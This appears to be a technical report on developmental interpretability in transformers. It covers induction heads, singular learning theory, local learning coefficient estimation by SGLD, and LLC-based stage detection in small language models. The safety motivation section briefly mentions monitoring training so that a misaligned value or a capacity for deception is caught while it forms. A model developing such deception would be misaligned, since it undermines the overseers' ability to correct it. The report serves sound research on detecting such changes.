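# Developmental interpretability: stages in transformer training and whether they rebuild a model's internal concepts

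## Training checkpoints, induction heads and what it would mean to rebuild a concept

Developmental interpretability is the study of how the internal structure of a neural network forms during training. Most interpretability research instead takes a finished network and tries to identify the algorithms it runs. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares that work to anatomy and developmental interpretability to embryology. If a researcher finds where a half-trained model stores a concept and training then continues, the finding may not hold for the later model, and the model's answers alone may not show whether it does.

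### Checkpoints and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, usually measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token has risen to about 1.1 times its earlier value.

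Training lowers the average loss through a long series of small changes to the weights. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that this average combines many things a model may be learning at different times, so a smooth loss curve can hide these separate changes. To study them, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. Few developers publish checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted 154 for the Pythia family of open research models and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Pythia or from even smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

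*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for every token position. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, and a last step turns the sum into predictions. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from that position and each earlier one. It gives most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query, and adds a transformed copy of their contents to the current position's stream. The other main kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

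A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A feature is a direction in those activations that represents something a person can describe. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates each activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature fires on the current token. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

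A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a quantity can be read from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though Kendiukhov warns that the model may not use it. Ablation tests cause and effect more directly. The researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with its average, and sees how the prediction changes. In small Pythia models, Trott and a collaborator found heads that attend from an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". They then ablated those heads at successive checkpoints. This made the models worse at telling the senses apart, except at early checkpoints, where the models could not yet do so.

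### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose a passage has already mentioned the Dursleys, a name the model handles as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has just reached the second "urs". An induction head finds the first "urs" and predicts "leys". Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

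1. In the first layer, a previous-token head has copied into every position some information about the token just before it. The position of the first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from that copied information. Its query at the second "urs" amounts to "urs", which matches the key at the first "leys".
3. The head's attention therefore falls on the first "leys". The head copies that token's identity forward and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

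The second head's keys are shifted by one token. Because this head depends on the output of the first, a standard transformer with a single layer cannot carry out this procedure. The procedure does not depend on the name, and it works just as well on a repeated string of random tokens.

Researchers identify induction heads using random strings. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's probability. This definition specifies behaviour but leaves the mechanism open, and the same team saw evidence in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, of induction heads that use information about token positions instead of shifted keys.

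In the 2022 work, Anthropic researchers tracked 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, as the gap between its loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. The gap stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there, at almost the same value in models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared between those two points, as did a visible bump in the loss curve, the only stretch of training in which the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

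The change also made some predictions worse, in a way that makes the link to induction more convincing. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at predicting the "leys" of a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was limited. They had only about 15 points in time for the large models, and some broader ability to chain heads across layers might have formed in the same window and caused the other changes. They therefore ran two kinds of experiment to test for causation. In one, they let each head blend the key of the current token with the key of the token before, so that an induction head no longer needed a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper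 models acquired it sooner. In the other, they ablated heads one at a time and found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, so their evidence there was the timing, the analogy with small models, and individual heads that passed the random-string test and also matched words across English, French and German. They rated the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as having medium, correlational support.

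Later work supports that claim less well than the observation behind it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains ten worked examples and the model must complete an eleventh. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which output a compact code for the task. When they ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights lost about as much performance as when they ablated random heads. Results differed on the measure that compares the 50th token with the 500th, so the two groups had partly been measuring different things and calling both in-context learning. There is also theoretical support for the abrupt formation of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for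 In-Context Learning*, proved that training a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, and observed that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head.

### The proposal of 2023

If a bump in the loss marks the formation of one circuit, other circuits may have their own, less visible signs. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) built a research programme on that hope in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to understand a network one transition at a time as it forms, rather than all at once when it is finished. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what a model learns, though not all of it, arrives in sudden transitions for this approach to work.

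The mathematics came from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that can jump between qualitatively different solutions as data accumulate. Ordinary training instead follows a single path of gradient descent through the space of weights, and the founders of developmental interpretability conceded that physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single path. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the geometry of the loss shapes both processes. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the post favourably but listed the relation between the ideal learner and gradient descent among the things the theory still lacked.

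The motive for developmental interpretability was safety. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described the aim as tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. At a minimum, detecting a transition would tell evaluators when to test a model and which weights to examine. More ambitiously, developers could intervene before a misaligned value or a capacity for deception had finished forming, or abort the run. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He argued that safety work needs to catch transitions because observers can't extrapolate through them as they can through the slow changes in between. Hoogland later became director of Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to the programme. In late 2024 he told the AXRP podcast, in *Jesse Hoogland on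 Singular Learning Theory* (2024), that Timaeus wanted to scale the tools up to frontier models as quickly as possible.

The founding post also listed ways the plan could fail. Transitions might account for too little of the important structure, or happen almost constantly. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures they produce might be too isolated from one another to explain the network as a whole.

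### Four things that reorganisation can mean

Even a reliable detector of transitions would not show what happened to the concepts a model already had. Researchers loosely describe a network as "reorganising", a word that covers at least four different events.

The mildest change is that the model gains a concept and keeps the rest. Xu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. They started each autoencoder from the previous one so that a feature kept the same index across checkpoints. Some features that fired on noise at first later fired on inputs with a shared meaning. Their example of a mature concept is a feature for user authentication that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". When such a feature forms, earlier findings about other concepts still hold, and only the list of the model's concepts needs updating.

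A concept can also be refined. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a crosscoder to compare checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once so that each feature keeps the same index across them. Some features detected a single token at first and later detected a whole grammatical group, such as nouns derived from verbs. This broadening continued after accuracy on the task had levelled off. Someone who had labelled such a feature early in training would have to widen the label, but it would still be attached to the right feature.

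Re-encoding, in which a concept stays but its direction changes, is more serious. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed 51 long-lived features in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. By step 1,000 of 143,000, each feature's firing pattern was already close to its final one, but its direction was still nearly unrelated to the final direction. When they put the step-1,000 directions into the finished model's representation, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). Some of the gap between early and late directions may come from the method, since they trained a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and matched features afterwards. But Xu and colleagues, who started each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, also saw directions drift after meanings had settled.

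Tests of behaviour can miss a re-encoding completely. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe trained before the rotation would then use the wrong direction.

In the last case, replacement, a new mechanism takes over the computation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers to label items from examples in the context. Early in training, the first-layer heads directly helped to lower the loss. By the end, cutting those heads off from the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, because second-layer induction heads had taken over. Yin and Steinhardt may have seen the same thing in Pythia. Many of their function-vector heads had high induction scores from around step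 1,000, which fell as their function-vector scores rose from about step 16,000. They favour the explanation that one mechanism replaced another, but they also consider that the heads may combine induction with something else, in which case nothing was replaced.

Only re-encoding and replacement could completely invalidate an earlier finding, and this report counts a concept as rebuilt if it has undergone either. After re-encoding, an old probe can fail even though the old account of which components compute the concept is still correct. After replacement, the probe may still work, but ablating the old circuit no longer has the effect the earlier study reported.

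Researchers disagree about which signs of development to study. Timaeus and its collaborators hold that the geometry of the loss reveals real stages. They look for these stages with the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change before the loss rises. Researchers who track features through training think development is better followed feature by feature, since much of it is gradual and each concept has its own history. Sceptics argue that stages identified from the geometry prove little about what a model computes or how it represents its concepts.

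## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The weight settings near a minimum of a model's loss whose loss is within a small tolerance of that minimum form a region of weight space. The region's volume shrinks as the tolerance does, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent that governs how fast. Watanabe had already defined a learning coefficient for a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) defined one for the neighbourhood of a single minimum and worked out how to estimate it in large networks, building on a 2023 preprint by three of them.

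### Volume near a minimum

Write L(w) for the loss at weights w, averaged over the whole distribution of data, and w* for the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around w* for which L(w) − L(w*) is less than ε. When ε is very small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in most simple cases. With m = 1, making the tolerance 100 times tighter makes the volume 100^λ times smaller. A low LLC therefore means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the minimum is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information, with each halving of the tolerance adding about λ bits to the description needed to specify the weights.

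Four small losses, each with a minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves.

- x² + y². The region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. The LLC is 1.
- (x + y)². Only the sum of the two weights matters, so they can slide along the line x = −y at no cost. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length depends only on the size of the ball. The LLC is 1/2.
- x⁴, with a single weight. The region is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4.
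- x²y². Either weight can move freely while the other is zero, so the region is a cross with arms along both axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1 its area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The power of ε gives an LLC of 1/2, and the extra logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2. Because of that logarithm, tightening ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ makes the cross about 7 times smaller instead of 10.

When a loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. A weight with a quadratic term contributes 1/2, a weight with a quartic term contributes 1/4, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. If a model has d weights and all their terms are quadratic, its LLC is d/2, the largest value possible. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective number of weights.

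Losses such as x²y², in which the weights interact, need a more general method, which is to change coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers, with u₁ raised to 2k₁, u₂ raised to 2k₂ and so on. The change also multiplies the volume element by powers of the same variables, with exponents h₁, h₂ and so on. The LLC is the smallest of the ratios (h + 1)/(2k), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that tie for smallest. The loss x²y² is already a product of even powers, with h = 0 and k = 1 for both weights, so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the volume element by u, so the LLC is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

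Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them is practical only for small or special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the coefficient in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient for transformers.

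### What curvature misses

The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar way to describe a minimum. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the second derivative is positive. At zero, the second derivative is 2 for x², but 0 for both x⁴ and a direction in which the loss never changes. The rank therefore doesn't distinguish x⁴ from a flat direction, although their LLCs are 1/4 and 0. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer the LLC.

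Unlike the Hessian, the LLC does not measure how sharply the loss curves. Both 100x² and 0.01x² have an LLC of 1/2. People often describe the LLC as a measure of how flat or broad a minimum is, but Hoogland and colleagues warn that the idea of breadth is misleading, because widening a quadratic basin does not change the LLC.

For the same reason, the LLC does not depend on how the model is parameterized. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. Such a change stretches or squeezes the volume by a bounded factor, which alters the constant c but not the exponent. Hessian-based measures lack this property. In many networks, scaling one layer up and the next one down changes the curvature without changing the function.

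The rotation of the residual stream that makes old probes fail is one of the changes of variables that leave the LLC unchanged, so the LLC can stay the same when a model only re-encodes its concepts. An LLC curve could show a re-encoding only if the geometry of the loss also changed in some other way.

A low LLC also does not mean that the model has found a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, w, that outputs w⁸ times a trivial function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. At w = 1, where the model computes the trivial function, the LLC is 1/2. At w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, the LLC is only 1/16. The LLC measures how precisely this particular model's weight must be set to maintain a solution. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and they suspect that the LLC and the complexity of the algorithm are more closely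 related in real networks.

### The free energy formula

The Bayesian learner in Watanabe's theory keeps a probability for every setting of the weights instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior and, after n examples, gives each setting a posterior probability proportional to its prior times e^(−n·loss). The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of that product summed over the region, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Watanabe's formula for large n is

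F ≈ n · loss + LLC · log n,

where the loss and the LLC are those of the best point in the region. A rough argument explains the second term. With n examples, a learner can hardly separate two settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of settings that close to the minimum is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.40 and an LLC of 50. After 1,000 examples, the free energy of A is 500 + 10 × ln 1,000 ≈ 569, and that of B is 400 + 50 × ln 1,000 ≈ 745, so A has the lower free energy despite its higher loss. After 10,000 examples, A is at 5,092 and B is at 4,461, so B has the lower free energy. The two free energies are equal near n = 3,230.

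The change is abrupt because a difference in free energy is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The odds go from more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of A, a hundred examples before the crossing, to more than 6,000 to 1 in favour of B, a hundred examples after it.

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning in such models as a series of these jumps, called the singular learning process, with each jump leading to a region with lower loss and higher LLC. If B had both lower loss and lower LLC, the posterior would favor B at every sample size (apart from smaller terms that the short formula omits), and there would be no crossing.

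This theorem describes Bayesian learning as data accumulate, not gradient descent over time. The n in the formula counts examples rather than training steps, so the formula does not predict when gradient descent will move from A to B, or whether it ever will. Levine (2026) likewise notes in *Math for AI safety* that the theory is exact for a Bayesian learner but does not carry over directly to gradient descent.

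Cullen and colleagues study grokking, the sudden improvement on unseen data that some models show long after they have fitted their training data. The data set is fixed, so the number of training examples, n, does not change. They use the LLC only to ask which of two solutions with nearly equal loss a Bayesian learner would favour, and they attribute the timing of the switch to optimisation. In their account, the model moves from a higher LLC to a lower one, whereas in the singular learning process the LLC rises as n grows.

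### A toy model under both kinds of learning

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of learning in a network small enough for exact analysis. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them into two hidden numbers, and uses those to approximate the original six. Its 18 weights consist of two per input, which define an arrow in the plane, and one bias per output.

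The important solutions in this network are regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five of the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, it represents all six. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. Each LLC is half the number of constrained directions. At the 6-gon, the only free movement is to rotate the whole figure, which leaves 17 constrained directions. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias are also free, which removes three more and leaves 14.

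Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian posterior at a range of dataset sizes and sorted them by polygon. They calculated from the free energy formula that the change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon would come at n = 601, and in the experiment it came between 600 and 700. This good match depends on a term that the short formula omits. The losses and LLCs alone would put the change near 445. The rest of the delay comes from the prior, which favours small weights and therefore the 5-gon. Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against making much of the comparison there.

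They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon. In most of the 30 runs, the network stayed at one solution. In the others, the loss plateaued at the value for a known polygon, then dropped suddenly to the value for another, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the Bayesian posterior, also plateaued at the losses of known polygons.

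SGD made eight different transitions, most of them between variants of the 4-gon. One led from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and one from the 5-gon to a variant called the 5⁺-gon, in which the unused output has a small positive bias. For six of the eight, the free energy formula also gives a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. For the other two, the Bayesian transition would occur at a sample size too small for the analysis to be conclusive. Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that the transitions a network goes through in training correspond to Bayesian transitions between the same solutions.

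Not every Bayesian transition also occurs under SGD. The change from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the Bayesian experiment, never occurred under SGD, even though 1,000 examples are enough to put most of the posterior on the 6-gon. The two solutions may be too far apart, a barrier of high loss may separate them, or the transition may be improbable.

The sample sizes also differ. The 5⁺-gon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.06180. The free energy formula therefore does not rank it above the 5-gon until about n = 1,600, yet SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon with 1,000 examples. Bayesian learning and SGD found the same solutions and mostly moved between them in the same direction, but their timing differed. The network also had only 18 weights, and the researchers already knew what its solutions looked like.

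### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead uses the average rise in loss when weights are sampled at random near w*. If the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, and the probability of sampling a particular setting falls off with its rise in loss ε as e^(−nβε), then the average rise is λ/(nβ). Multiplying it by nβ recovers λ.

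1. Define a localised posterior, in which the probability of weights w is proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²). L is now the loss on the n examples available. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a higher loss counts against a setting, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly distance from the checkpoint does.
2. Draw samples from it by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The chain starts at w*. Each step changes the weights by (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus random noise of variance η, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch. The first term lowers the loss, the second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving.
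3. Record the loss along the chain, discard the early steps, and average the rest, usually over several chains. The estimate is nβ times the difference between this average and the loss at w*.

The four settings interact, and a bad choice of any one of them can spoil the result.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, because Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average loss matches the free energy to leading order. With a million examples, nβ is then about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found such large values awkward, because the step size has to be small, the gradient then outweighs the noise, and the chains have to be much longer. They used the batch size in place of n, which made nβ only 21.7 for their language models. At that setting, an estimated LLC of 50 would mean an average rise in loss of 2.3 nats, enough to cut the probability of the correct token to about a tenth of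 its value. The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerated rise in loss shrinks to zero, so estimates at such a high temperature describe the shape of the loss on a much coarser scale.

If the localisation is too weak, the chain can escape to a region of lower loss, and the estimate may be negative. If it is too strong, the pull towards w* overwhelms the gradient and the estimate no longer depends much on the loss. For difficult cases, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 for their two-layer language model and 300 for a one-layer one.

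A step size that is too large makes the chain unstable and the estimate too high or infinite. The estimate is too low if the chain ends before it has spread out, which happens when the step size is too small or the chain is too short. Lau and colleagues therefore advise running the chain until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can signal a serious underestimate.

Strong localisation makes short chains workable. With a step size of 0.001, the chain settles along a flat direction within tens of steps at γ = 100, but would need thousands at γ = 1. Hoogland and colleagues could therefore use 20 chains of only 200 steps for each checkpoint of a language model, though the two-layer model, with about three million weights, still took around 200 hours on one graphics processor. They also gave every checkpoint the same sequence of batches and random noise, which smooths the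 curve. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* points out that no theorem guarantees that SGLD converges in such a setting. Researchers judge convergence by inspecting the chains.

### A quadratic example

A case simple enough to solve exactly shows what localisation does to the estimate. Suppose the checkpoint is a true minimum with three directions, and along each the loss rises as ½hw², where h is the curvature. The true LLC is 3/2 whatever the curvatures are. Under the localised posterior, the weight along each direction follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is ½h times that variance. Multiplied by nβ, it contributes

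½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A direction therefore counts for its full half only when nβh is much larger than γ. The table gives the contributions for three directions in which nβh is 900, 100 and 1.

| nβ × curvature | True contribution | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 10 | Estimate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
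| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.250 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.705 | 0.995 | 1.244 |

With γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.70, less than half the true value, and the gently curved third direction adds almost nothing to it. In effect, the estimator counts the directions that are steeply curved compared with the localisation. This can be useful to know about a network, but it is not quite degeneracy, and it can change while the LLC stays the same. If training raised the third direction's entry from 1 to 100, the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.95, although the true LLC would still be 1.5.

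Where the true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues rely on relative values, comparing models under the same conditions and with the same sampling settings. This is a sensible way to remove differences caused by changing γ, but it does not remove the effect of steepening, because the curvature changes while γ stays constant. A rise in the estimated LLC may therefore mean that the loss has become less degenerate or that already curved directions have become steeper, and we cannot tell which from the LLC curve alone.

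### Estimates in the middle of training

Developmental interpretability applies the estimator to checkpoints throughout training, where several of the theory's assumptions fail. For example, Watanabe's theory assumes that the loss is the negative log-likelihood of independent examples, but a language model's training loss averages predictions over all the overlapping prefixes of a passage. Hoogland and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on a small transformer they had trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. When they substituted a proper likelihood, the checkpoints kept the same order and the estimates barely changed, except at the last checkpoint.

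Another assumption, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best settings of the weights describe the same probability distribution. It holds when the model can reproduce the true distribution of the data exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. They also conjecture that, for suitable γ, the coefficient of the localised posterior equals the LLC, but they have not proved this or established which values of γ are suitable.

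The most serious violation is that a model in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, because elsewhere some nearby weights have a lower loss. The estimator still gives an estimate, but the slope of the loss now affects it. Along a direction with slope g and no curvature, the chain drifts downhill until the localisation balances the slope, and the direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ. If nβg is 10 and γ is 100, the contribution is −1, which would make the estimate of 0.70 in the example above negative.

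Chen and colleagues had a related problem with their most degenerate 4-gons, where chains moved to solutions with lower loss and the estimates were negative. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. After adjusting the step size for each solution and discarding the chains that escaped, they estimated an LLC of 7.7 for the 5-gon (true value 7) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (true value 8.5).

For transformers, Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as the localisation is strong enough, but strong localisation also makes the estimator miss gently curved directions. They regard it as an open problem why the method gives sensible results away from a minimum. They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of some function other than the loss, one for which the current weights are at a critical point, but they do not identify that function.

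## The case that loss geometry reveals stages of development

Theory does not guarantee that the LLC estimator works in the middle of training, but experiments can test whether its results are useful. Researchers can compute an LLC curve without looking inside the model, mark the points where the curve pauses, and check whether the model was learning different things on either side of each pause. Hoogland and colleagues did this for two small transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on regression problems, in a study posted in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the central empirical result of developmental interpretability.

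The LLC is attractive because researchers can estimate it from the weights, the data and the loss, without any prior idea of what the model is learning. A plateau in the LLC curve could therefore in principle point to a change that nobody had thought to look for. Tracking induction heads, by contrast, requires knowing beforehand what an induction head is.

### Drawing the boundaries

The method is based on the Bayesian learner's jumps between regions of weight space. Similar jumps occurred in ordinary training of the toy model with polygon solutions. Hoogland and colleagues expected a larger model to change more gradually, with brief periods of stability between changes. The LLC should hold steady during these periods, so they used plateaus in the LLC curve as stage boundaries.

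A stage boundary is therefore a pause, and the change happens between boundaries. People usually picture the reverse, with a sudden transition separating two quiet periods. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the 2024 version of the study, describes a boundary as a point at which some structure or behaviour has finished forming. A developer who watched for boundaries during a training run would learn of a change slightly after it was complete, since nobody can recognise a pause until the curve has started to move again.

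The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly used one in every 100 steps. For the regression model they used 190 checkpoints, with extra ones early in training.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing curves through noisy points.
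3. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the size of the slope reaches a local minimum that is also below a small tolerance.

The logarithm in the third step gives more weight to late changes. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so an LLC that rises by 1 every 100 steps has a slope of 10 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 10,000. Hoogland and colleagues chose this scale because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

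The tolerance matters when the LLC rises, slows down and then rises again. The slope may never reach zero, so the tolerance determines whether the slow period counts as a plateau. Four of the eight boundaries in the study lie between stages in which the LLC moves in the same direction. When the LLC rises and then falls, its slope has to pass through zero, so the boundary is clear whatever the tolerance. The result also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of log time, and critics can object to these choices. Once a researcher has fixed all these settings, the procedure finds the boundaries with no further human judgement.

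### The language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, the design Elhage and colleagues had used to work out how induction heads operate. It has about 3.4 million weights and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly five billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The procedure divided this run into five stages, labelled LM1 to LM5.

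| Stage | Last step | Tokens seen by then | Loss | Estimated LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 0.09 billion | falls | rises | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | 0.67 billion | falls | rises | Common short sequences and use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | 0.87 billion | falls | falls | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion | falls | rises | Induction heads and in-context learning |
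| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.1 billion | falls | rises | None known |

The loss has no clear plateaus at these boundaries. To find out what the model was learning in each stage, the team scored its predictions and attention heads for each ability they suspected it was learning.

In LM1 the model learned bigrams, or which tokens tend to follow which. The bigram score is the cross-entropy between the bigram frequencies in the training data and the model's predictions, averaged over 5,000 positions. Its minimum is the entropy of those frequencies, which the model would reach if it predicted exactly like a table of bigrams. At the end of LM1, the model was within about 0.3 nats of this minimum. In a sample passage, the tokens it had learned to predict better included the second halves of "te-ll" and "ab-out".

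Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the plateau at step 900 more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each pair of tokens is rarer, so the period in which a model learns pairs may be less distinct.

In LM2 the model learned common n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens such as "L-in-ux". The team tested it on entries from the full GPT-2 vocabulary that their smaller vocabulary splits into n pieces, using the first 1,000 for each n. The n-gram score is the model's average loss at position n of ordinary text, divided by its average loss on the last token of these n-grams. The division corrects for improvement on n-grams that comes from the model getting better at using context in general. A score of 1 would mean the model predicts the n-grams no better than ordinary text at that position. The score rose sharply during LM2.

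Predicting from n-grams requires information about which tokens are the most recent and what order they came in. The positional embedding, a learned set of vectors that encode each token's position, provides this information. When the team set these vectors to zero, the loss hardly changed at any checkpoint up to step 900, but after that the predictions got worse. By step 6,400 the vectors lay roughly along a line, with 94.2 per cent of their variance in one direction, compared with about 61 per cent for a random walk. This arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

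The induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. In LM3, the previous-token matching score began to rise for two heads in the first layer. This score is the attention a head gives to the token just before the current one, averaged over 10,000 sequences of random tokens. In LM4, the prefix-matching score began to rise for two heads in the second layer. This score uses random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and then appears again later. It measures how much attention a head gives from the second A back to B, as an induction head should. In-context learning also improved in LM4. The team measured it much as Olsson and colleagues had, by comparing the losses on the 500th and 50th tokens.

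The mechanism requires this order, and a boundary in the LLC curve at step 8,500 separates the two halves of the circuit. The curve therefore shows more detail than the single bump in the loss that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads.

But the circuit had begun to form well before either stage. Hoogland and colleagues measured K-composition, which is how much the keys of a second-layer head read from the part of the residual stream that a first-layer head writes to. If W is the matrix the first-layer head uses to write and M is the matrix the second-layer head uses to match queries to keys, the score is the size of the product of M and W divided by the product of their sizes. The score depends only on the weights, so it can reveal a connection that the model is not yet using.

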